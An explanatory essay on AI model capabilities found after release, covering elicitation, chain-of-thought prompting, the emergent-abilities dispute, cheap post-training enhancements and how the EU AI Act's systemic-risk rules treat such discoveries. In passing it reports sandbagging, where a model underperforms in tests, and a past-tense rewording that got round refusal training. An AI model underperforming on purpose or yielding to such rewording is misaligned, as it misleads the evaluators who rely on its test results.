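# AI capabilities discovered after a model is released, and the duty to reassess systemic risk

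## General-purpose models, the firms that build on them, and what counts as a capability

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many distinct tasks, from translating a letter to writing software, and that other firms can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Their developers test them before release, partly to find out whether anyone could use them to do serious harm, but they do not find everything. The European Union's legislators acknowledged this in the AI Act, which they adopted in June 2024. In recital 111, one of the numbered paragraphs at the front of the law that set out its reasons, they wrote that "the full range of capabilities in a model could be better understood" after its release or when the organisations that use it interact with it (European Commission, *Recital 111*).

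The sentence comes from a passage on how to decide which models are advanced enough to need extra rules, and the legislators then proposed the amount of computation used in training as a rough stand-in for capability. But the sentence also matters for risk assessment. If people learn some of what a model can do only by using it, then a risk assessment that the developer finished before release rests on incomplete knowledge. Someone has to notice the other capabilities when they appear, and a firm that can act on them has to learn about them.

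### One model and three firms

Duties under the AI Act depend on a firm's role. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. A downstream provider supplies an AI system that includes a model. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than private purposes. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a study of the legal obligations between these actors, identifies six primary categories of actor in the same article, but these three are enough to follow a model from its developer to its users.

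*Recital 97* says that a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Suppose a developer in California trains a language model and rents out access to it through an API, a connection that lets other firms' software send text to the model and receive its answers. A software firm in Tallinn uses the model to build an assistant for water utilities. The firm gives the assistant the utility's maintenance records, a page of standing instructions and permission to open repair orders. A municipal water company then buys the assistant, and its engineers use it every day.

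The Californian provider knows what data went into training, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that much of this information stays inside the company. Because the model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider may also be able to see the model's inputs and outputs, as far as its contracts and privacy law allow. It would not see them if it had released the model for download. Even with access to the text, the provider does not see the pumps, cannot tell whether a repair order was sensible, and may not realise that the text concerns a waterworks.

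The firm in Tallinn sees how the model behaves with the records, instructions and permissions the firm supplied. But when the assistant does something surprising, the firm's programmers may be unable to tell whether the model or their own software caused it, because they have neither the training data nor the provider's internal results. Only the water company sees the consequences, such as an order to replace a working valve or a warning about a pump that failed a week later. Yet its engineers may not know which model the product uses, or that the supplier switched to a newer one last month.

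Evidence of an unexpected ability can be split among firms, so that no single firm has all of it. The problem grows with the number of products built on the model. Bengio and colleagues observe that a model's use across many sectors makes it hard for developers and regulators to track everything it supports.

One firm can also hold several roles. OpenAI provides models and builds ChatGPT on them, and the Act's definition of a downstream provider expressly covers a firm that integrates its own model. Such a firm sees the surrounding software as well as the model, so it knows more than a firm that only supplies the model, but it still cannot see what users do with the answers. The model itself may also change down the chain, as *Recital 97* notes that other firms may modify or fine-tune it into a new one.

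### Ability, tendency and opportunity

A capability is something a model can do under given conditions, and those conditions are part of the capability's description. For example, a model may be able to translate a typed Polish lease into readable Dutch but fail on a photograph of one. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code for providers, lists fourteen capabilities from which large-scale risks may arise, including offensive hacking, long-range planning and a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

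A propensity is what a model tends to do when it could act in more than one way. For example, a model that does not know the source of a quotation could say so or make up a plausible book title, and some models tend to make one up. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses this tendency to "hallucinate" as its example of what providers must examine besides capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how human control over AI might fail, argues that showing a system can complete a task tells us little about when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

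An affordance is something that a model's setting lets it do. For example, a model that has drafted an email can send it only if the user has connected a mailbox. Connecting the mailbox changes the effects the model can have without changing its capability to write the message.

Elicitation is technical work to bring out the most a model can do, so that a test measures its abilities accurately. For example, a tester who sees a model get a long sum wrong might ask it to write out each step and show it two worked examples. A harness, which many researchers call scaffolding, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A simple harness runs a spreadsheet formula the model has written, returns the error message and lets the model try again. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, as distinct from the power used to train it. Letting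 a model work on a school timetable for ten minutes instead of ten seconds uses more inference compute.

The way a model is tested can greatly change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It recommends that developers test a model in the setup people will use, because testing the bare model gives a wrong picture of how it will behave as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report the abilities of AI models, argues more bluntly that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one test configuration unless it comes with an account of how the researchers elicited the ability.

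### What a passed test and a failed test prove

Test results therefore set a lower bound on what a model can do. Success in a sound test shows that the model can do at least that much under those conditions, while failure shows only that it failed with the prompts, tools and computing budget used. Another tester, or a customer with a better harness, may later succeed at the same task, so the bound rises as people become better at using the model.

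*Frontier Lag* traces this observation to Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour and calls the problem the "evals gap". Models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation. The audit also credits METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, with evidence that on some agent tasks the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version. That work dates from 2024, and the effect may well differ in size for 2026 models.

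A model's measured capability also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Some testers report pass@5, which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task in 30 per cent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The higher figure is the relevant one for a person who can check the answers and discard the bad ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of leading developers' practice, records results of this kind in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

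The argument has two limits. First, a passed test can mislead. Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice formats let models reach correct answers by shortcuts, which inflates scores, and a model may have seen the test questions in its training data. Second, if skilled testers with good tools and generous budgets repeatedly fail to elicit an ability, that is some reason to doubt that the model has it. This reason is stronger the harder they tried, but Bengio and colleagues warn against concluding that the risk is low because testers found none, particularly where the testers had limited access or resources.

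### Four things that people call a new capability

When a newspaper or a regulator reports that a released model has shown a new capability, at least four things may have happened. They call for different responses, so it helps to name them separately.

An *unelicited ability* is one that the model had at release but nobody had brought out. Sometimes the testers used weak prompts or gave up too early, or a safeguard hid the ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got round this training just by putting the request in the past tense, so the model could produce the answer all along. Experiments have also produced "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than elsewhere. Better testing before release could in principle have revealed all such abilities.

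An *added ability* comes from something joined to the model or done to it afterwards. The addition may be a tool, a harness, a larger budget of inference compute, or fine-tuning, which is further training on extra data. The maintenance records and the permission to open repair orders are both additions. An addition can also produce an ability or behaviour that it was not meant to produce. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer and more empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. Strictly speaking, the fine-tuning changed a propensity rather than an ability. Either kind of change is hard for the model's provider to detect, because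 it happens at another firm and the usual tests may miss it.

A *rare behaviour* is one that was possible from the start but occurs too seldom for a test to catch. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance that *n* independent test conversations all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations, 10,000 tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing it, and a tester would need about three million for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A product that handles 100 million conversations a week would produce it about a hundred times a week. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for harmful behaviour, can improve the odds of detection by focusing tests where testers expect trouble, but it helps only with trouble they can imagine.

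Real cases are harder to classify than the formula suggests. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The benchmarks may have missed this behaviour because it was rare, or because they tested the wrong things, in which case it might not have been rare.

With *changed circumstances*, the model's abilities stay the same, but one of them matters more. The ability to write convincing messages in a bank's name is a nuisance in a model with a few thousand users and more serious in one with a hundred million. The ability to find flaws in a certain kind of control software becomes more dangerous when waterworks across Europe install that software. Samwald and colleagues allow for this in the Code, where the possible sources of risk include the number of users,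 the balance between attackers and defenders, and the vulnerability of the surroundings that a model may affect. Testing the model again would return the same score, so somebody has to monitor these circumstances instead.

The line between an unelicited and an added ability is the least sharp of these divisions. The Code lists harnesses, tools, fine-tuning and extra inference compute as means of elicitation, but downstream firms also use them to extend a model. A workable test is whether the provider could have brought out the ability at release with the methods and equipment that existed then. Suppose the water company's engineers notice that the assistant predicts pump failures from old maintenance records. If similar records were easy to obtain at release, the provider could have discovered the ability, so it was merely unelicited. If the prediction depends on a tool that the Tallinn firm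 invented a year later, the ability was added. The Code similarly says that assessments should cover surrounding software and inference compute "as reasonably foreseeable", which leaves plenty of room to argue about what a provider ought to have foreseen.

### Systemic risk, the AI Office and the Code

Most discoveries about released models have no bearing on the AI Act's additional duties, which concern systemic risk, a danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models in particular. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, so the threshold rises as the field advances. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual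 or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on the model and use it.

The model would very likely pose a systemic risk if it enabled people with little training to break into the control systems of water companies in many countries, but a single wrong repair order at the water company would not count as one. Samwald and colleagues single out four systemic risks in the Code: cyber offence of this sort; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation of people on a large scale; and humans losing the ability to direct a model or shut it down.

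The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose models. It is not a separate legal entity for this purpose, and the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. Providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the Commission received the final text on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter, one of three, concerns only the few firms whose models carry systemic risk.

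Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter.

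## Abilities found in released models, 2020 to 2023

Several years before the Code existed, people who had no part in building GPT-3 were finding out what it could do. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That was ten times as many as in any earlier language model of the same general design. Developers had usually prepared a language model for a new task by fine-tuning it on examples of that task, but GPT-3 could often do without this. Instead, a user could use few-shot prompting, which meant writing a few solved examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives and continues, and then adding an unsolved one. For instance, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model would supply the French. Prompting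 does not change the parameters, so the same model can translate and do arithmetic without being retrained for either. Brown and colleagues also listed datasets on which GPT-3 still struggled with this method.

OpenAI's own researchers made this discovery, but few-shot prompting allowed users to make later ones. Writing a prompt takes only an account and some patience, while fine-tuning takes training data, computing power and some access to the model's parameters. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, give an early example from *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game. The game ran on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-play, and players learned to steer it to any subject they liked. Its maker had apparently designed it for one purpose, and someone who tested it only as a game would not have found that players could use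 the whole model.

### Asking a model to show its working

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google Research reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the wording of the solved examples in a prompt could determine whether a model seemed able to reason. They gave models arithmetic word problems and varied only the answers in the examples. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. The other version includes the working (two cans of three make six, and five plus six makes eleven). Both prompts end with a new problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys six more. After the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. After the prompt with the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

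The team tried this "chain-of-thought prompting" on five collections of maths problems and on models from several families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Eight worked examples were enough for most of the tests. On GSM8K, a widely used set of maths word problems, the largest PaLM model's score rose from 17.9 per cent to about 57 per cent. The largest GPT model's score also more than doubled, although Google's researchers were outsiders with no control over its training. With eight examples, PaLM beat a GPT-3 model that other researchers had fine-tuned for such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers.

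Two control experiments help to explain why chain-of-thought prompting works. The method makes a model write more before it answers, so the extra computation alone might have raised scores. To test this, the researchers had models write a row of dots instead of the working, and scores were about the same as without the method. Scores were also about the same when the working came after the answer, which suggests that the models normally use the intermediate steps to reach the answer. The method helped only models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, since smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical working and scored worse than without it. On single-step problems, it improved scores little or not at all.

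Four months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples were not necessary. The team, from the University of Tokyo and Google, replaced them with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." They sent the question and this sentence to the model, collected the reasoning it wrote, and sent everything back with a request for the final answer. They mainly tested text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 that they accessed through OpenAI's API.

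| Test | Correct without the sentence | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Following a coin through four possible flips | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The sentence did not help with everyday knowledge, and carefully written examples still worked better on the arithmetic tests. When Kojima and colleagues reworded their request for the final answer, the coin test score without the sentence rose from 12.8 to 53.8 per cent, so part of the apparent gain on that test came from an unusually low starting score. Scores on MultiArith and GSM8K hardly changed with the same rewording, so the gains there are much more reliable evidence.

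This was an unelicited ability, as defined earlier, because OpenAI could have typed the same five words into the same model before release, with no new tool or further training. The general idea was already known, as other researchers had got models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" in 2021. The published work does not show whether anyone at OpenAI had tried the sentence. But a pre-release test that recorded 10.4 per cent on GSM8K would have understated the model's ability by a factor of four, and a customer could have found the higher score in an afternoon.

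Developers now train some models to write out their working without being asked. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, describes a newer class of "reasoning models" that handle tasks in many steps after large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The 2022 trick of asking for the working should therefore add much less to a current model than it added to text-davinci-002. That is little evidence about how much undiscovered techniques could add.

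### Predictable overall, surprising in particular

In February 2022, between the two prompting papers, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic gave a general account of such surprises. They began with a pattern that developers rely on when deciding how much to spend. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve if developers increase the model's size, training data and computing power in the right proportions. Developers can predict this curve from smaller models. On average, lower loss also goes with better results on many tasks.

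A model's average performance can be a poor guide to its performance on a single task. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion got 8 per cent and the full model 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on a broad multiple-choice exam. All the versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, barely better than guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent. The paper compares this with weather forecasting, where a forecaster can predict next summer's average temperature with some confidence, but the temperature on a particular day with much less. One task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely departs from its curve.

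Ganguli and colleagues also argued that whole areas of a language model's competence, whatever its size, may stay unknown until somebody happens to type something that calls on them, because the model accepts text on any subject. A developer cannot work out which questions to ask by adding computing power. This is the part of their argument that fits the step-by-step prompt and *AI Dungeon*, and it applies even to a model whose training ended long ago. Most of the debate that followed, though, concerned the jumps in ability between small and large models.

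### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, June 2022) gathered dozens of these jumps and called them emergent abilities. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays near the level of guessing as models grow, then climbs well above it past some threshold. Chain-of-thought prompting meets the definition because it starts to help only in large models.

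The size at which an ability appears varies between models. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. According to the paper, better training data may bring an ability within reach of a smaller model. It is also hard to tell why a model has failed at a task. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM, a much larger model, later did better than chance without the major design changes they had suggested.

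In April 2023, three Stanford researchers questioned whether the jumps were real. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed them mainly to the way researchers had scored the answers. Many tests give a point only if the entire answer is right. If a model gets each of an answer's *L* parts right with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect answer is about *p*ᴸ, so small, steady increases in *p* can make the score rise sharply.

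Take a task with ten steps and six models of increasing size, each somewhat more accurate per step than the one before.

| Model | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |
| F | 99% | 90.4% |

From model A to model C, accuracy per step rises by 20 percentage points, but success on the whole task rises by fewer than three. From model D to model F, accuracy rises by 19 points and success by almost 80. A short test exaggerates this contrast. With 100 tasks, model A has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero and model B a 55 per cent chance, so a tester could easily conclude that neither had the ability at all. The example assumes that an error in one step does not affect the next, which is rarely true of real tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same assumption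 about the parts of an answer and admit that it is false, but find that it still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

They then tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, performance on the longer sums showed the familiar jump. When they rescored the same outputs by how far each answer was from the correct one, digit by digit, performance improved steadily instead. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

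Wei's group had already warned in its June 2022 paper that scoring only perfect answers could disguise gradual gains. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, the group found that the loss had been improving in small models while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer's team later replaced the multiple-choice score for LaMDA with one that takes account of the probability the model gives to each option, and the jumps on those tasks disappeared.

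Wei makes a more practical objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply on his website. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer like 37 doesn't help. Partial credit would be valuable if it let researchers predict when models will answer perfectly, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. He adds that performance on some tasks jumps even under less strict metrics. For example, the loss itself has a sharp kink when the task is to turn phonetic notation into ordinary spelling.

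Later research has not settled whether these jumps come from the choice of score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that some discontinuities remain under smoother measures. In some experiments, for example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups, one good at the task and one bad. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still finds abrupt changes during training on several continuous measures at once, though in models far smaller than any commercial product. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a proposal to compare models by their loss instead of their size, with an ability appearing once the loss falls below a certain level. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, still presents the suddenness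 of such abilities as an open question. The choice of score seems to account for many of the famous jumps, but some probably have another cause.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. The institute's article suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought his work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

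This reassurance helps regulators only with forecasting. Where accuracy per step improves smoothly, a provider that records it and uses large test sets should be able to anticipate a harmful ability while the rate of complete success is still near zero. In the table, the results for models C and D would let a provider anticipate the result for F. That is a good reason to ask providers for finer scores than pass or fail. The late rise in the rate of completing all ten steps is still real, though, and it matters because harm usually depends on the finished task.

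The dispute has even less bearing on discoveries after release. Both sides compare models of different sizes on tasks already chosen for measurement. Kojima's team quadrupled a single finished model's score on GSM8K by adding a sentence to the prompt. Even if scores rise smoothly with model size, researchers can't use that trend to predict the discovery of a better way to use a model already on sale.

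### What others can add to a finished model

By the end of 2023 researchers had published so many ways of getting more from an existing model that it made sense to compare them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call them post-training enhancements and sort them into five kinds, which overlap in practice:

- *Tools*, such as teaching a model to use a calculator or a web browser.
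- *Prompting*, which includes solved examples and step-by-step reasoning.
- *Scaffolding*, or harnesses. AutoGPT, which gave GPT-4 a task list, a memory and access to the internet, was the most popular new project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out.
- *Solution choice*, in which the model produces many answers and some method picks the best.
- *Data*, meaning fine-tuning on better examples. One group had a model write coding puzzles and solve them, kept the solutions that ran correctly, and trained the model on those.

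Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten more points in mathematics may represent a larger or smaller advance than ten more points in general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each gain into the extra training that would have produced it. Suppose a developer trains a model with computing power *C*, and an enhancement then raises its test score. If the developer would have needed computing power *C′* to reach the same score by training a bigger model without the enhancement, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the enhanced model does as well on that test as an unenhanced model trained with five times as much computing power.

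The researchers ran no experiments of their own. For most techniques, they searched the original paper for a case in which a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. Dividing the computing power used to train the larger model by that used to train the smaller one gives a minimum for the enhancement's gain. For example, Toolformer is a model of 6.7 billion parameters that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests is more than 20. It showed no significant gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

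The estimates below come from the survey by Davidson and colleagues. The two right-hand columns show the cost of any fine-tuning as a share of the original training cost, and the cost of each answer as a multiple of the usual cost.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on three kinds of question | about 0.1% | 1× |
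| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language test, less on others | none | 5× to 50× |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| LATS, an agent that searches among possible actions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80× |
| A checking model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked code | over 22 on a coding test | about 0.04% | 1× |

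Most of the enhancements in the survey scored above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The survey quotes an estimate of about $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4. A tenth of one per cent of that is $50,000, which a small firm or a university department could afford, though this excludes staff costs. Enhancements that make each answer 80 or 200 times more expensive are a burden for a firm with millions of customers, but much less of one for somebody who needs a single good answer.

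The paper acknowledges that its individual estimates are not very reliable. Researchers who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when the result is favorable. On some tests extra training barely helps, so even a modest improvement converts to an enormous estimated gain. One calculation in the paper gave a figure of 1.2 million for a model that was fine-tuned on mathematics and took a vote among its answers, and the paper treats results of this kind as a sign that the method fails in such cases. Two of the 13 estimates, including the one for Toolformer, compare models from different families.

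The estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning depends heavily on the models and tests used. The figure of 9 comes from PaLM, whose largest version had received too little training for its size, which made the enhancement look strong by comparison. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeat the calculation with data from Anthropic's models on eight other tests, most of them less mathematical. Seven of the gains fall between 1.2 and 2. The eighth is meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Applying any number from the table to a new model would therefore be unwise. The survey more firmly supports the conclusion that many cheap techniques, from many different groups, produced gains on particular tests that would have been expensive to get by training.

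Compute-equivalent gain is also undefined for some of the additions that ought to worry a safety tester most. It compares an enhanced model with a larger unenhanced one, but a language model of any size needs added tools to run code or operate a machine. The measure therefore cannot be applied to systems such as one from a 2023 project, in which researchers connected GPT-4 to the web and to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemical substances. It is also unknown how the gains from several enhancements combine. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several serve the same task, but they had too little data to measure them. They also observe that larger models often benefit more from an enhancement than smaller ones, so experience with an older model may understate what outsiders can do with a newer, larger one.

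The survey recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available and leave a margin for better ones developed later. With this "safety buffer", protective measures start before a model reaches the level that the developer considers dangerous. Anthropic had already adopted a version of this in 2023. It counted a test task as passed if the model succeeded in one attempt out of ten, and treated the warning level as reached once the model had passed half of the tasks. The right size for the buffer is hard to establish because it depends on techniques that do not exist yet, and the survey's estimates vary too widely to help much.

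Rules that single out models by the computing power used to train them, as the AI Act later did, will miss an enhancement that uses a thousandth as much. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could manage with smaller safety buffers if they monitored how customers use a model through its API and restricted dangerous uses. A developer that has released its model for download cannot monitor or restrict its use in this way.

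## How the AI Act provides for later discoveries, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, less than a year after OpenAI described GPT-3. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the finished law, explains that the Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. Some uses are illegal. Others, such as screening job applicants or detecting exam fraud, count as high-risk and are subject to strict requirements. The draft had no separate category for a model that people could put to any of these uses.

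The two institutions that had to agree on the law filled this gap differently. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its text on 6 December 2022. That text would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to "general purpose AI systems" but left the Commission to work out the details in a later act. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and proposed duties directly for providers of "foundation models", then a common name for such models. Before release, these providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and document any they could not remove. Smuha attributes these duties to the rapid spread of generative AI, especially after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. That explains the Parliament's text better than the Council's, since the governments agreed theirs within a week of the launch and must have been negotiating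 it for some time.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Under the compromise of December 2023, all providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them and deal with the risks. The Parliament had framed its duties around development and release. The final text also covers risks from a model's use, which is important for abilities discovered later.

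### What the Act took from product-safety law

Smuha calls the Act essentially product-safety law. The legislators modelled it on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common rules for goods such as toys, machinery and lifts. Under these rules, a manufacturer has to check that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it, and remains responsible for it after the sale. National authorities inspect goods in shops and can order a manufacturer to withdraw dangerous ones. A firm may have to recall a kettle whose handle melts after a year of use, even though it passed every test.

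The Act follows this pattern most closely for high-risk AI systems. Their providers must manage risk throughout a system's life, with regular review and updating (Article 9), and collect data on how the system performs after sale (Article 72). Both duties are easier because a high-risk system has an intended purpose. This is the use a provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, according to a legal update on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. A firm that sells recruitment software, for example, knows to look for unfair treatment of applicants.

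The provider of a general-purpose model can't draw up such a list from its instructions, because customers may use the model for almost anything, and other firms finish the product by adding tools and data. The provider also keeps changing the model. If the model runs on the provider's own servers, it can correct a fault for every customer overnight, but it can't correct or recall copies that have been downloaded. *Recital 112*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open-source release, and gives this as a reason for telling the AI Office about such models early.

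### Recital 111 and the problem of classification

Recital 111 places the sentence about later understanding between the definition of high-impact capabilities and the statement about training computation. Read in that order, the sentence describes a practical difficulty in classifying a model at release, when some of its abilities are not yet visible. The amount of computation, by contrast, is known before training ends. The European Commission's copy of the recital shows that the legislators wanted regulators to adjust the computation threshold over time and add benchmarks to it. They also wanted the Commission to be able to classify individual models that the threshold missed.

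The sentence creates no duty to reassess, and as part of a recital it could not. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU law has no binding legal force, although judges use recitals to interpret unclear articles. The legal effect of a discovery therefore depends on the articles, whose rules differ according to whether the model already counts as posing systemic risk.

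### A discovery about a model below the threshold

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. Under Article 52, reproduced on Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the high-impact condition or the provider learns that it will.

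Suppose a developer trained a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, two fifths of the threshold. A year after release, a customer builds a harness that makes the model much better at finding flaws in industrial control software. If the compute-equivalent gain on this task is 5, the model performs it as well as an unenhanced model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold.

The presumption still does not apply, because it depends on the number of operations used in training, not on the results. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including everything that updated the parameters. A provider that generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. It need not count tests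 or red-teaming. A customer's harness does not change the parameters, so it adds nothing to the training total, however much inference compute it uses. If the provider then fine-tuned the model to work with the harness, using a thousandth of the original training computation, the total would rise to 4.004 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, but the total would still be below the threshold even allowing for that margin.

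As worded, Article 51 refers to high-impact capabilities, and computation is only one way to show them. The European Commission accepts that a model belongs to the class from the moment it has such capabilities. But it also takes the view that, until it adopts further benchmarks or thresholds, only computation can trigger the duty to notify. The provider in the example may therefore learn about the harness and have no clear duty to report it. The provider also has no official benchmark for judging whether its model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission's *General FAQ* even labels the whole capability test the "compute threshold condition".

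The remaining route is designation, in which the Commission decides that an individual model poses systemic risk. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. *Annex XIII* of the Act, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria for deciding whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. They include the number of parameters, the training data and computation, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can access and its reach. The law presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

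These criteria can account for a model's harness. In a set of questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission says that a model below the threshold could pose systemic risk because of its scaffolding, reach or scalability. The criteria can also account for changed circumstances, since a model may qualify through its number of users without becoming more capable. They are less suited to propensities, because a model that very occasionally does something disastrous may have ordinary test scores and few users.

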